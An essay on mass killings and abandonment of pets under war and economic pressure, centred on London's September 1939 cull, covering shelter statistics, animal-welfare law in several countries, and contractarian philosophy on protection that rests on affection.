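# Mass pet culls and abandonment under war and economic pressure

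## The episodes, the law and the terms

In the first week of September 1939, as Britain went to war with Germany, Londoners took cats and dogs to vets and animal charities to have them killed. The usual figure is about 400,000 animals. Most were healthy, no bombs had yet fallen on the city, and the government had not ordered anyone to bring them in. It is the best-known case of pre-emptive killing, in which an owner has a healthy pet killed because the owner expects harm later.

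In other episodes, governments at war have ordered people to give up their animals or made the animals hard to feed. People fleeing fighting or disaster have left pets behind, in the Gulf as recently as March 2026. In recessions, newspapers and shelters report that owners are giving up animals they can no longer afford, though the evidence for this is weaker than the headlines suggest.

Pets live safely mostly because people are fond of them. This is affection-based protection, since a cat cannot bargain with its owner or take anyone to court. In each of these episodes, people's fondness for their pets conflicted with a danger, a cost or an order. How often fondness prevailed is first a question about animals, but it has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because one proposal for keeping people safe from very powerful AI systems is that the systems should care about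 people.

### Relinquished, abandoned, stray

News stories about pets in hard times tend to rely on shelter intake, the number of animals that enter shelters. In *Epidemiology of Dog and Cat Abandonment in Spain (2008–2013)*, Fatjó, Bowen and colleagues (2015) had to divide that number into relinquished animals and strays before they could use it. In their terms, an owner relinquishes an animal by taking it to a shelter and abandons it by deliberately leaving it somewhere else. A stray is an animal at large and outside any shelter's control, whether abandoned or lost. An owner who gives a dog to a cousin has also relinquished it in the ordinary sense, but shelters don't record that dog.

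Suppose a town's shelter takes in 100 dogs one year: 30 handed in by their owners, 20 lost and 50 abandoned. The next year it opens new kennels, works through its waiting list and takes in 120 dogs, of which 50 were handed in, 30 were lost and 40 were abandoned. Intake has risen by a fifth and abandonment has fallen by a fifth, perhaps because some owners who would have abandoned a dog found a place for it. A reporter who had only the totals would wrongly report that abandonment had risen.

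Lost pets can make up a large share of strays. In 18 towns around Barcelona in 2009, Fatjó and colleagues counted 792 stray dogs in the shelter's records, of which 272, about a third, were returned to their owners. Of the 197 strays with a microchip, 146 were returned. Among the other 51, staff could not reach the owner in 23 cases, the central database had no entry yet in 17, and the owner refused to take the dog back in 11. Chipped dogs are not typical. People who don't chip a dog may also be readier to abandon it, and some of the unreachable owners may not have wanted to be found.

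Even careful writers use the terms inconsistently. The same paper's chart of why owners brought animals to shelters is labelled "reasons to abandon". Spanish law uses a different definition. Law 7/2023 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) treats a roaming animal as abandoned unless its owner has reported the loss within 48 hours. A dog that slips its lead on Friday, and whose owner spends the weekend looking for it instead of filing a report, is legally abandoned by Monday. Anyone who compares counts of abandoned animals across countries, or across the year in which a definition changed, has to check which definition each count is based on.

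### What an owner may lawfully do

In most countries a pet is its owner's property, and the owner may have it killed painlessly without giving a reason. In England and Wales, for example, section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, by action or inaction, if the person knew or ought to have known that the animal would suffer. The section exempts "the destruction of an animal in an appropriate and humane manner". Section 9 requires anyone responsible for an animal, which always includes the owner, to take reasonable steps to meet its needs. The Act lists five: a suitable environment, a suitable diet, normal behaviour, company or separation as the species requires, and protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease. The list does not include being kept alive, and section 9 has the same exemption for humane killing.

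The environment department (Defra)'s explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* confirm that killing an animal humanely is not in itself inconsistent with the duty to look after it. A British article on animal law, *Analysing the Arguments For* (2023), concludes that an owner "remains free to kill, or authorise others to kill, her animals", whatever her reason. But section 7 of the Act makes it an offence to give an animal a poison without lawful authority or reasonable excuse, whether or not the animal suffers, so the law treats an owner who uses rat poison at home differently from one who pays a vet.

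The law in 1939 was no stricter about painless killing than it is now. The Protection of Animals Act 1911, then in force, also punished unnecessary suffering, and Defra describes section 4 of the Animal Welfare Act 2006 as an attempt to replicate that protection in simpler form. Londoners who had a healthy dog put down painlessly were acting within the law.

The Abandonment of Animals Act 1960 made it a crime to abandon an animal without reasonable cause, even temporarily, in circumstances likely to cause it unnecessary suffering. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 repealed that statute and replaced it with the duty in section 9. According to Defra, anyone who leaves an animal without taking reasonable steps to make sure it can fend for itself and live independently breaches that duty, which is an offence, and may commit a second offence under section 4 if the animal suffers. An English owner who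 can no longer keep a pet may therefore give it to someone else or have it killed, but may not abandon it. Someone fleeing a flood could still argue that they had done all that was reasonable "in all the circumstances", since the duty includes those words.

Scotland kept a separate offence of abandonment. The official notes to section 29, in the Scottish Government's *Animal Health and Welfare (Scotland) Act 2006* (2006), describe two ways of committing it: abandoning an animal in circumstances likely to cause it unnecessary suffering, and leaving it unattended without adequate provision, even when the owner means to come back. Few cases reach a prosecutor. The Scottish Government's *Animal welfare prosecutions reported by the Scottish SPCA* covers the animal charity's cases from 2011 to 2019, and abandonment accounts for 60 of the 1,543 entries in its table of offences, or 3.9 per cent.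 This share does not show how often people abandon animals, because an inspector must find out whose animal it was before reporting anyone.

In Germany, killing any vertebrate without a "reasonable ground" is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and the owner's consent does not count as such a ground. *Der Straftatbestand der Tierquälerei* (2026), by the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), explains the phrase as any comprehensible and ethically defensible ground, such as food production, disease control or scientific work, and adds that economic reasons alone are not enough. On that reading, an owner who has lost a job and cannot pay for dog food has no right to have the dog killed, though fear of an air raid would be a harder case. Austria has a similar rule. *Der vernünftige Grund für die Tötung von Tieren*, by the animal protection ombudsman of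 Styria (Tierschutzombudsstelle Steiermark), describes the test as weighing the animal's interests against competing ones, and as stricter than the criminal code's ban on wanton killing.

How much the German rule restrains people in practice is less clear. In 2024, courts convicted 1,156 people whose most serious offence was under the Animal Protection Act. Of the 1,146 sentenced under adult law, 47 received prison terms, 43 of them suspended. These figures undercount offences, because statisticians file a case under the general criminal code whenever it also involves an offence from that code. They also cover every offence under the Act and every kind of vertebrate, so they don't show how many owners were punished for killing a pet. Legal writers quoted by the research service call the provision a "toothless tiger". One of the service's sources, a study of farm cases by Hahn and Hoven, found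 that prosecutors dropped most complaints. It also found that, because the victims cannot speak, the authorities rely on inspections and on animal charities or private people to bring cases to them. In pet cases, a neighbour may well notice a missing dog, but someone other than the owner still has to report the killing.

Spain's Law 7/2023 is more specific. Article 27 forbids killing pets except for the safety of people or animals, or because of a public health risk that the competent authority has justified. It also bars shelters and veterinary clinics from killing pets for reasons that include money, overcrowding, failure to find an adopter in time, old age and treatable illness. A vet may still end an animal's life to spare it suffering from a condition beyond recovery that seriously compromises its quality of life. The Ministerio de Derechos Sociales' public leaflet, *Ley 7/2023, de 28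 de marzo*, describes this exception more loosely, as cases where the animal's welfare is compromised. Article 25 bans abandonment, and article 21 requires civil protection plans to include measures for animals, which could be important in an evacuation.

The Spanish ban is firmest against everyday reasons for killing a pet. It leaves exceptions for safety and public health, which a government would probably cite to justify a cull in an emergency. The law also excludes hunting dogs, leaving them to other European, national and regional rules. Yet when Fatjó and colleagues asked shelters in 2013 why owners gave up their animals, the end of the hunting season was among the three most common answers.

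### Where the figures come from

Animal charities usually publish the first figures, and in a crisis they may be the only ones counting. But a charity sees only the animals that reach it, often speaks while it is raising money, and may estimate a national total from a few premises. Official statistics are seldom available to check these figures. Fatjó and colleagues found no consistent official data on stray animals in Western countries, and most of the data that exists comes from animal associations and non-profit shelters. Sound figures can also mislead when compared. The same paper cites 246,397 strays in the United Kingdom in 2010 and 126,100 in 2011, but the number of strays did not halve in a year. The larger figure covers dogs and cats, while the smaller one covers only dogs that local councils handled.

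Each entry in a shelter's records is an actual animal, but the categories and totals can mislead. Koralesky, Rankin and Fraser (2023), in *Animal sheltering*, reviewed research that relies on such records and then discussed it with staff of an animal charity in British Columbia. Staff there must enter any animal left outside the shelter or found unattended as "stray" in their database, so the label does not show that the animal had no owner. People who call to relinquish a cat are usually told there is no room and put on a waiting list, and owners' requests rank below cases of abuse or neglect unless the animal is in imminent danger. A full shelter will therefore record fewer relinquishments in a bad year than owners wanted to make. National totals are also hard to compare across years because the set of shelters changes. The list used for the Spanish survey grew from 289 private and non-profit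 shelters in 2008 to 356 in 2013. The shelter directors also filled in the questionnaires themselves, which Fatjó and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Records can still correct a common belief. Of the dogs that entered Spanish shelters in 2013, 33.7 per cent arrived from May to August, a third of the year, although many Spaniards blame the summer holidays for abandoned dogs.

Records of why people give up pets are less reliable than records of which animals they give up. Many databases have room for only one reason, but half of the cat owners in one survey that Koralesky and colleagues cite had several. Another team telephoned 67 people whose recorded reason was "moving". Fifty-seven confirmed that they were moving, but people also mentioned landlords' restrictions, and seventeen confirmed other reasons, including the animal's behaviour. Researchers who observed shelter work noticed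 that people giving up a pet tended to blame someone else, such as a landlord or a relative. Shelter staff are unlikely to question owners who give a war or a recession as the reason.

Maps can mislead in the same direction, because two problems can be common in the same districts without affecting the same households. Morris and Steffler, whose work is also in the review, found that dog relinquishments and home foreclosures in part of California were concentrated in the same districts, but when they matched addresses, only one of the 248 relinquished dogs came from a foreclosed house. Foreclosure may still have contributed to more cases, since an owner might have moved out before giving up the dog, and a dog left behind in an empty house would not be in the relinquishment records.

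Surveys of the public reach people who kept their pets, but they are poor at finding people who abandoned one, because those people signed no form at a shelter and have good reason to keep quiet. Sample size also limits them. A Spanish telephone survey of 1,045 people a year estimated that there were 4,764,000 dogs in 2008 and 4,674,000 in 2009. Those estimates are given to the nearest thousand, but a sample of that size cannot detect a fall of two per cent.

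There are no such surveys of pet owners for 1939, but there are diaries and letters. These are the best evidence of what people felt and argued about at the time, and they reveal motives far better than shelter forms do. But few people wrote diaries, and a family that quietly kept its dog had little to record. Memoirs written decades later need more caution, because by then the writers knew when the bombs had come and whether the dog would have survived them.

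## What it means for protection to rest on affection

In most countries the law leaves a healthy pet's life in its owner's hands. Philosophers described that kind of dependence long before there were animal welfare acts, and the usual starting point is David Hume's *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist people or make them feel its resentment. People would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and the creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever people wanted. Hume calls human compassion and kindness "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will". He adds that this is plainly how humans relate to animals.

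Hume's reasoning depends on his view of justice as a set of rules about property and promises that people keep because they all gain by it. A farmer who takes his neighbour's corn risks the neighbour's anger, so both do better under a rule against taking it. Taking from a creature that can't hit back carries no risk, so a rule against it would be useless to the strong, and Hume thinks a rule of justice binds no one unless it is useful.

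Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that Hume had not made rough equality of power a condition of justice in his earlier Treatise. She notes that children, who make no laws, can still hold rights under the laws adults agree on. On her charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to cover them. This reading fits pets better than the blunter one, since the conventions of the strong now include statutes against making animals suffer.

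Hume also mentions a case in which gentle usage failed. Europeans, he writes, felt so superior to the native peoples of the Americas that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The case shows that Hume didn't think compassion would reliably protect people when justice didn't. It offers little direct evidence about pets, though, because the colonists were not fond of those people as an owner is fond of a dog.

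Hume argues that if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises or property rights, because people would help each other unasked. They would hold back only when helping would hurt them more than it benefited the other person. Families come closest to this. A well-loved dog lives in something like such a family, which is why it can usually do without rights. But even a perfectly benevolent owner would stop helping a dog when doing so hurt the owner more than it benefited the dog, and most owners give a dog's interests less weight than their own.

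### How contractarians leave animals out and let them back in

Contractarianism is the view that moral duties come from an agreement among parties who can make and keep one. The agreement is hypothetical, so what matters is what the parties would accept. In David Gauthier's Morals by Agreement, a leading modern version, self-interested people limit what they do to one another because each gains from the others' cooperation, and only those who cooperate share in the gains. Dogs cannot agree to follow rules, even if they help people by guarding their houses.

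Peter Carruthers worked out the consequences for animals in his book *The Animals Issue* (1992). He prefers the word "contractualism" and builds on John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Rawls imagines people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in society. Scanlon imagines people who know all about themselves and look for rules that nobody who wanted free agreement could reasonably reject. In the chapter *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers argues that animals have no rights in either version, because only rational agents choose the rules and they have no reason to give rights to anyone else. His argument doesn't depend on animals feeling nothing, and his later essay, also called *The Animals Issue*, assumes that most animals have conscious experiences and can suffer. He thinks they lack the ability to govern their behaviour by general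 rules and to consider what would happen if everybody adopted a given rule.

Animals seem to be left out of the social contract because the parties would gain nothing for themselves by including them. Their inability to make an express agreement cannot be the reason, since nobody makes one, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*.

Animals still gain some protection through the people who own or love them. Someone who kills a neighbour's dog wrongs the neighbour, much as if he had set fire to the neighbour's car. The duty not to kill the dog is indirect, meaning that it concerns an animal but is owed to a person. Carruthers finds a second source of such duties in public concern for animals, which he compares to people's love of old buildings. The owner of a fine ancient house may have a duty not to pull it down on a whim, because so many others care about it. But if it is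 his only home and he can't live in it without altering it, he may alter it. Carruthers argues that duties about animals likewise give way when someone's more basic interests are at stake.

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Moral rights come from the rules that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another.
2. Each party accepts rules for the sake of its own interests, which include the things it owns and cares about.
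3. Animals are not rational agents, so they are not parties, and the parties have no reason of their own to give them rights.
4. Therefore animals have no rights under the rules.
5. The parties would agree to respect one another's property and, within limits, one another's deep concerns. Some of them own or love animals.
6. Therefore people have duties concerning those animals, and they owe these duties to the owners and animal lovers.
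7. Such a duty lapses when the owner or animal lover waives it or stops caring, and it gives way to another person's more basic interests.
8. Therefore an animal is secure only while somebody who counts wants it to be, and while nothing weightier conflicts with that wish.

English law on pets has nearly this shape, since it leaves painless killing to the owner. German law, which does not, fits less well.

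Someone can reject step 1 and still accept step 8 as a description of how pets live, because what keeps a cat alive is a question of fact, separate from the ethical dispute over whether it has moral rights. Even if a cat has such rights, they don't protect it unless someone enforces them.

### Regan's objection

In his 1985 essay "The Case for Animal Rights" (not his 1983 book of the same title), Tom Regan objects that contractarianism protects only animals in which enough people take a "sentimental interest". His examples are companion animals, whales, baby seals and the bald eagle. Farm animals and laboratory rats also feel pain, but few people mind, so our duties concerning them shrink, perhaps to nothing. Regan thinks the same reasoning gives monstrous results for people. On a crude contract theory, apartheid would have been wrong only if enough white South Africans had been upset by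 it. Rawls avoids that result by having the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own race. But his theory still leaves out young children, who have no sense of justice, and Regan insists that torturing a child wrongs the child, not just the adults who mind.

The objection applies even to pets, the animals people love most. A particular dog may have only one person who loves it. If that person gives up on it, the dog has to rely on people's general fondness for dogs, and far more people will donate to a shelter than will take home an elderly terrier. Regan doesn't think more kindness would solve the problem, because kindness follows people's existing sympathies. He gives the example of a generous racist who is sincerely kind, but only to members of his own race.

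In the 1983 book Regan also attacks the veil itself. He asks why parties who can be ignorant of their own character and social position could not also be ignorant of their species. Parties who might turn out to be dogs would make rules that protected dogs. Carruthers replies in the 1992 chapter that human beings constructed morality to make life together possible, and that someone who lets the parties forget they are rational agents can no longer explain where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. In the later essay he adds that the veil should hide only what most people already consider morally irrelevant, such as race or sex, and that people disagree about whether species is morally relevant.

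Carruthers concedes a good deal in this second reply. Norcross, another philosopher, objects that all the well-known contract theories beg the question against animals, and Carruthers admits that the designer of Rawls's veil relies on prior moral beliefs. He falls back on Scanlon's version, in which people who know exactly who they are would veto rights for animals because of the burden those rights would impose. This version is harder to call question-begging, but it makes the animals' position depend openly on what people are willing to give up.

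### Children, pets and the argument from character

Carruthers has to explain separately why children have moral standing, since a baby is no more a rational agent than a cat is. His main argument is that social stability requires it. People care about their infants and aged relatives as deeply as they care about anything. If those relatives were protected only as property, the state could use them in painful experiments and compensate their families, who would fight back. Rational parties would foresee this and give every human being full moral standing.

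He illustrates the difference with a car. Your cherished Mercedes blocks the mouth of a mineshaft in which another man is trapped, and you won't be back for five days. He may wreck the car to get out, even if his life is in no danger. No parent would let a child be treated the same way. The child's protection still rests on affection, but the parents' affection is so strong, and so likely to turn violent if thwarted, that the parties turn it into a right.

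Carruthers argues that people's attachment to pets doesn't give pets moral standing. He thinks the attachment is rarely deep enough and may be a product of particular cultures rather than human nature. Even if it were enough, only the species that people commonly keep as pets would gain standing. He expects most people to agree that it would be wrong to keep a pet if a child had a life-threatening allergy to its fur, and unreasonable to take up arms if the state ordered a dangerous dog put down.

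Carruthers offers no evidence about how much owners will put up with. Owners can resist without weapons by hiding a dog or refusing to leave home without it. They can also vote, which gave them some influence over wartime food policy. Still, he is probably right that very few would kill for a pet. A government under enough strain can withdraw any concessions owners win for their animals by milder means.

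Carruthers uses the argument from character to try to protect animals that nobody loves. In his example, Astrid leaves Earth for ever in a private rocket with only her cat for company, and out of boredom she uses the cat as a dartboard. No animal lover will ever find out, so she offends nobody, yet almost everyone would call her act wrong. In the chapter *Contractualism and Character*, Carruthers explains that it is wrong because it is cruel, and shows the kind of indifference to suffering that would make her dangerous to people. Rational parties know that they will sometimes need help and that people often act without calculating, so they would agree to cultivate sympathy for one another. In a society like ours, sympathy for animals comes with it. Astrid has failed to develop the character that this agreement requires. Someone who had it would spare the cat for the cat's own sake, even though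 that character is valuable because of what it does for people.

This partly answers Regan, because it condemns secret cruelty to an unloved animal. But Carruthers himself calls the resulting constraints on how people treat animals minimal. He thinks almost any legitimate, non-trivial motive excuses causing an animal to suffer, and his example is a technician who tests detergents on animals for a living. He also argues that painless killing need not be cruel, because we sympathize with a dead person over the plans that death cut short, and an animal has no such plans. Finally, he believes that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people varies by culture. In a society without pets, someone who slowly strangles a dog because he thinks it improves the meat may have nothing wrong with his character.

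An owner who has lost her job, or who expects bombing, takes her healthy dog to a vet, who kills it painlessly. The argument from character gives no ground for criticising her, because her motive isn't trivial and the dog doesn't suffer. It does give grounds for criticising Carruthers's hit-and-run driver, who leaves a dog howling at the roadside because he is late for the hairdresser. It probably gives none for criticising a family who left their dog behind while running for their lives. A competing pressure is anything that makes it harder for a protector to go on protecting, whether a danger, a cost, an order or a goal. The argument from character gives people a reason for restraint only when they are under no serious competing pressure. Carruthers more or less accepts this, writing that sensitivity to animal suffering is admirable only when it doesn't interfere with purposes of more direct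 moral importance.

His evidence for the link between the two kinds of cruelty is also thin. The later essay cites an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, who told him that the charity had collected a great deal of material showing the link. But a charity that prosecutes cruelty sees the worst offenders, who are not much like frightened or bankrupt owners. In 1992 Carruthers went further and urged people to care less about animals, because sympathy for them distracts from human hunger. If people did, animals protected only by sympathy could not contest the change.

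Other writers in the same tradition give animals more protection. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a contract can give many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment", though perhaps less standing than people have. Benjamin Elmore revises Scanlon's theory so that people owe duties directly to common companion animals. If either is right, the philosophical case for excluding pets is weaker than Carruthers thinks. But in an earlier paper on conflicts between human and animal welfare, Cohen (2008) allowed that the norms the parties agree on might give no guidance or inconsistent guidance in tragic or catastrophic cases, which is when a pet most needs them.

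### Three ways affection can fail

An owner under stress can care about an animal and still give it up, or even have it killed because they care. Philosophers who discuss indirect duties mostly ask whether anyone cares about the animal, which isn't enough to predict what will happen to it.

Suppose that keeping a pet makes the pet better off by *b* and the owner worse off by *c*, and that the owner gives the pet's good a fraction *w* of the weight they give their own. The owner keeps the pet as long as *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. For Hume's perfectly benevolent people, *w* is 1, so they stop helping only when *c* exceeds *b*. If *w* is 0.5 for an ordinary owner and *b* is 10, the owner will keep the pet as long as *c* is below 5.

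Affection can fade, which lowers *w*. If *w* falls to 0.2, the same owner gives up the pet once keeping it costs more than 2. This can happen without a war or slump, for example when a puppy grows into a large dog or the child who begged for it leaves home. If fading were the main cause of losses, they would be spread over good years and bad, so a sharp rise that began and ended with a crisis would be evidence against it. Owners whose affection had faded would probably make little effort to find the animal a new home, and free pet food would be unlikely to change their minds. A long crisis might also gradually weaken affection, in which case losses would come late and continue after conditions improved.

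Other pressures can outweigh affection without weakening it. If the cost rises from 3 to 6, the owner with a *w* of 0.5 gives up the pet and grieves over it. Such losses should increase with the cost, starting among owners with the least money or the most expensive animals. They should fall when the cost does, for instance because a pet food bank or an emergency shelter that admits dogs has opened. These owners can be expected to look for another home for the animal first and try to get it back later. Under a state order, officials make the decision, and their only reason to spare a particular dog may be the trouble its owner could cause. An enforced order can therefore be expected to take animals from devoted and indifferent owners alike, except those who manage to hide them.

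Owners who still love a pet can also act on a false belief about what is good for it. An owner who wrongly expects the pet to die slowly in terror may decide that it would be better off dead. That owner now believes *b* is negative, so a larger *w* strengthens the case for killing. Devoted owners also dread losing the pet, so devotion does not necessarily make killing more likely on balance, but it no longer protects the animal. Killings of this kind are likely to depend on what people hear rather than on the actual danger, and may come before any harm does. Money would not prevent them, though better information might. The September 1939 killings look at first sight like a case of this kind.

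An owner who kills a dog because of a reasonable belief that later proves false deserves less blame than one who acted on a rumour, but the dog dies in both cases. If the animal really did face a painful death with no escape, killing it may have been the best thing anyone could do for it, and affection did not fail.

Motives can also be mixed. A man who can't afford his dog may tell himself that a quick death is kinder than a shelter, and may come to believe it. One way to distinguish the motives is to ask what an owner would do if somebody offered the pet a safe home for free. An owner who couldn't afford the pet would accept, probably with relief. One who had stopped caring would accept if it took no effort. One who was convinced that nowhere was safe would refuse, and letters and diaries occasionally record such a refusal.

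Enforceable rights would help most in cases where affection had faded, because a court can hold an owner to a duty the owner no longer feels. Where an owner acts on a false belief, rights would help if someone who didn't share that belief had to approve the killing. Where an owner can't afford to keep the animal, a right to be kept would help little unless someone else paid.

### Justice in a famine

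Rights would not guarantee pets' safety in a catastrophe. Hume held that justice lapses under extreme pressure. After a shipwreck, he says, a survivor may seize anything that will keep him afloat, whoever owned it. He thinks nobody in a starving, besieged city would die out of respect for property, and he describes war as a suspension of justice between the two sides. Some rules give way in less desperate conditions, as when a government opens private granaries without the owners' consent.

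Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion about the right to life. He imagines two divers trapped in a diving bell on the sea floor, who have six hours of oxygen and cannot expect rescue for twelve. One depends on the other for an injection she will need before rescue comes. He thinks the stronger diver may kill her to survive, and that doing so need not violate her rights.

Robustness here means the share of protected beings that stay protected as a given pressure rises. Both kinds of protection lose robustness at some point, so the useful question is which loses it sooner, and how much.

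Protection based on rights may last longer than protection based on affection. Hume argues that justice lapses when a whole society is close to perishing, whereas an owner may give up a dog over a rent increase. When ordinary justice lapses in war, the laws of war replace it because each side can still hurt the other. Creatures that can't retaliate have no such fallback. But affection sometimes survives where justice has collapsed. A mother in a besieged city keeps feeding her child after her neighbours have begun to steal, and some owners will share a ration with a dog.

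Young children are the closest human comparison to pets. Like pets, they can't retaliate and they depend on love, but they also have rights. If children do better than pets in the same famine, their rights may be the reason, or their parents may love them more. Even deep parental affection doesn't always protect children. Carruthers discusses societies that practised infanticide although parents were tender with the children they kept. Almost all of these communities lived at the edge of survival, and they killed some infants to prevent general starvation or to keep older children alive.

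## Killing pets to spare them: Britain in September 1939

Londoners had come close to killing their pets in large numbers a year earlier. In September 1938 Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia, and Britain prepared for war. The government handed out gas masks, and some people fled the capital. Others took their cats and dogs to animal charities. The historian Hilda Kean (2019), in *80 years ago*, names three that killed some of them: the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), Battersea Dogs' Home and Our Dumb Friends' League. The National Canine Defence League refused to. The crisis passed when Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Maggie Andrews (2017), in a review of Kean's book on wartime pets, writes that many owners had wanted their animals killed but that most had agreed to wait and see, so they still had their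 pets when the crisis ended.

Officials and charities began to plan for the next crisis. In April 1939 an official at Scotland Yard told the Home Office that the charities were willing to register, collect and label healthy animals and find them places outside London. That summer the Lord Privy Seal, the minister in charge of air-raid precautions, set up the National Air Raid Precautions Animals Committee (NARPAC). Charities and vets supplied most of its members, and several government departments sent representatives. William Mabane, a junior minister, later told Parliament that the Treasury had given the committee £1,000 and advanced another £1,500 for equipment (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 April 1941 vol 370 cc1017-8W*, 1941).

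Accounts differ on which animals NARPAC first set out to help. In *The Pets' War* (2017), an essay on Kean's book, Colin Dickey writes that the committee helped people move horses and other useful animals to the countryside but made no public provision for pets. Mabane said that it had started with animals in towns and taken on farm animals later. Both can be true, because towns had many working horses, and the committee could have started with those while doing very little for pets. A veterinary estimate put the number of horses, cattle, sheep and pigs in Greater London at 73,000, and the number of cats and dogs at two million.

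### The first week of the war

Britain declared war on 3 September, and owners began queuing to have their pets killed. The line at the animal shelter in Wood Green, north London, was calm and half a mile long. The police asked the RSPCA to keep its clinics open around the clock, and the charity's magazine reported that the killing went on "day and night" all week. *The Great Cat & Dog Massacre* (Kean, 2025), an extract from Kean's 2017 book, reports that the National Canine Defence League, which had refused to kill pets during the Munich crisis, ran out of chloroform. Electrocution took its place. The League's magazine called the episode the "September Holocaust", before that word had its present meaning.

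Disposing of the bodies was difficult too. The People's Dispensary for Sick Animals (PDSA), which treated poor people's pets, could not burn them fast enough, and the blackout ruled out fires at night. It buried many in a meadow at its sanatorium in Ilford, using forty tons of lime. Colonel Robert Stordy, NARPAC's chief officer, told the Sunday Express that he had watched 80,000 pets being buried in one night on reclaimed land in the East End. He said the sight upset even vets who had served in a war. The Northern Advocate's *Million British Pets Die* (1940) reprinted the interview in New Zealand. London Zoo killed its poisonous snakes in case a bomb let them out, and Time magazine reported that keepers who had spent 25 years with reptiles wept.

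On 7 September The Times reported that the charities' premises were full of dead animals and that thousands more were arriving every day. The same day, the Daily Mirror condemned the German ambassador, Ribbentrop, for leaving a chow called Baerchen behind at the embassy, and presented this as proof of Nazi brutality. Andrews notes that many readers offered Baerchen a home. Britons plainly still cared about dogs that week, but their sympathy went to one whose name and story were in the newspaper.

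Some people tried to stop the killing. Staff at Battersea urged owners to take their animals home, and Battersea killed fewer than other charities did. Vets, annoyed that the government had involved them so little, published their own leaflets, in which they claimed the role of dissuading owners. Nina, Duchess of Hamilton, an animal campaigner, had hundreds of dogs and cats driven from her London house to her estate at Ferne in Wiltshire. She appealed on the BBC for country homes for animals whose owners would otherwise leave them to starve or have them shot. Her scheme offered an alternative to killing, but it could take only a tiny fraction of the animals in the queues.

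Public criticism came quickly. In October a vet writing in the Eastern Daily Press called it "ghastly" that people were sacrificing their pets for no reason. In mid-November The Times complained that owners were still having large numbers of dogs destroyed merely because keeping them was inconvenient. The same month Christopher Stone, a popular BBC broadcaster, told listeners that killing a faithful friend needlessly was "letting the war creep into your home". By the following April Stordy was also calling the slaughter unnecessary, and pointing out that 500 vets were giving his committee their services free.

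### What the numbers rest on

The usual figure of 400,000 is for Greater London. The press reported it, and two later works gave the same number. One is a commemorative book by the RSPCA, which assigns the deaths to the first four days of the war, and the other is Brigadier Clabby's official history of the Royal Army Veterinary Corps. Kean counts these works as corroboration, but they may have taken the number from the press. Dickey reports that when Kean first asked the RSPCA's archive about the killings, staff replied that the surviving records held no evidence of any "massacre", although the charity's own magazine had described the work at the time.

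The RSPCA's ordinary workload gives some reason to doubt the figure of 400,000. In 1937 it killed 104,684 cats and dogs at its headquarters and branch clinics, or about 2,000 a week. In September 1939 it reported that the number arriving at its London clinics for destruction had doubled. If that means double an ordinary week, the largest animal charity killed about 4,000 animals while London lost 400,000. Private vets and other charities would have had to kill nearly all the rest, at close to 100,000 a day if it took four days. The doubling may instead refer to a longer period, in which case the first week could have been much worse. Stordy's 80,000 burials in one night would fit the higher total, but he was probably estimating as well. Hundreds of thousands of deaths are plausible, but the 400,000 figure is an estimate.

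Other estimates range from 200,000, which the RSPCA reportedly gave in October 1939, to the million in the Northern Advocate's headline. Early in 1940, Time put the British total above 500,000. These figures don't all cover the same area or period, so they can't be averaged. The Northern Advocate's figure, for instance, is for England in "the early part of the war", which by April 1940 could mean half a year.

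The 750,000 figure comes from Sir Robert Gower, the president of the RSPCA, who gave it at the charity's annual general meeting. Kean quotes him as saying that ordinary people had decided on the deaths of nearly 750,000 pets, but her figure for the first week is 400,000. Later writers have combined the two figures. RCVS Knowledge's *The National Air Raid Precautions for Animals Committee*, a history by a veterinary charity, says that between 400,000 and 750,000 pets died within a week of the outbreak of war. Some popular accounts also call 750,000 a quarter of England's pets. According to Atlas Obscura, NARPAC estimated that the country had six to seven million cats and dogs, so 750,000 would have been between 11 and 13 per cent of them.

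The figure of a quarter applies to London. Kean gives the 400,000 as about 26 per cent of the capital's cats and dogs, which implies a total of some 1.5 million. If the veterinary estimate of two million was more accurate, the share was 20 per cent. On these figures, between 74 and 80 per cent of London's cats and dogs survived the week. This survival rate is a rough measure of how well owners' affection protected animals during a severe scare. It is rough because some of the animals killed were old or ill and would not have lived long anyway.

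Kean also says that the 400,000 was more than six times the number of civilians whom enemy bombs killed in Britain during the whole war. Historians put the civilian deaths at 60,595, which gives a ratio of 6.6. But this compares one city's animals with a whole country's people, and it does little to show whether the owners' fears were reasonable. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the dead pets the bombs would have killed if their owners had kept them.

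### Who told owners to do it

The government did not order Londoners to have their pets killed, but many believed it had, and The Times printed a denial on 7 September. Official advice, which newspapers printed and the BBC broadcast, did mention killing pets. Clare Campbell, who wrote *Bonzo's War* (2013), puts much of the blame on this advice. Truthdig, drawing on a BBC article, quotes her as calling it a "national tragedy in the making".

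The advice came in a pamphlet called *Advice to Animal Owners*. Jacqueline Heron Wray quotes its opening recommendation to send or take household animals to the country before an emergency if at all possible. The pamphlet ended by telling owners who could not leave a pet with neighbours that "it really is kindest to have them destroyed". Wray, RCVS Knowledge and Atlas Obscura all name NARPAC as the publisher, but Dickey says that NARPAC never advocated destroying pets. If the pamphlet was NARPAC's, as seems likely, his statement is too strong, because the committee recommended killing as a last resort for animals with nowhere to go.

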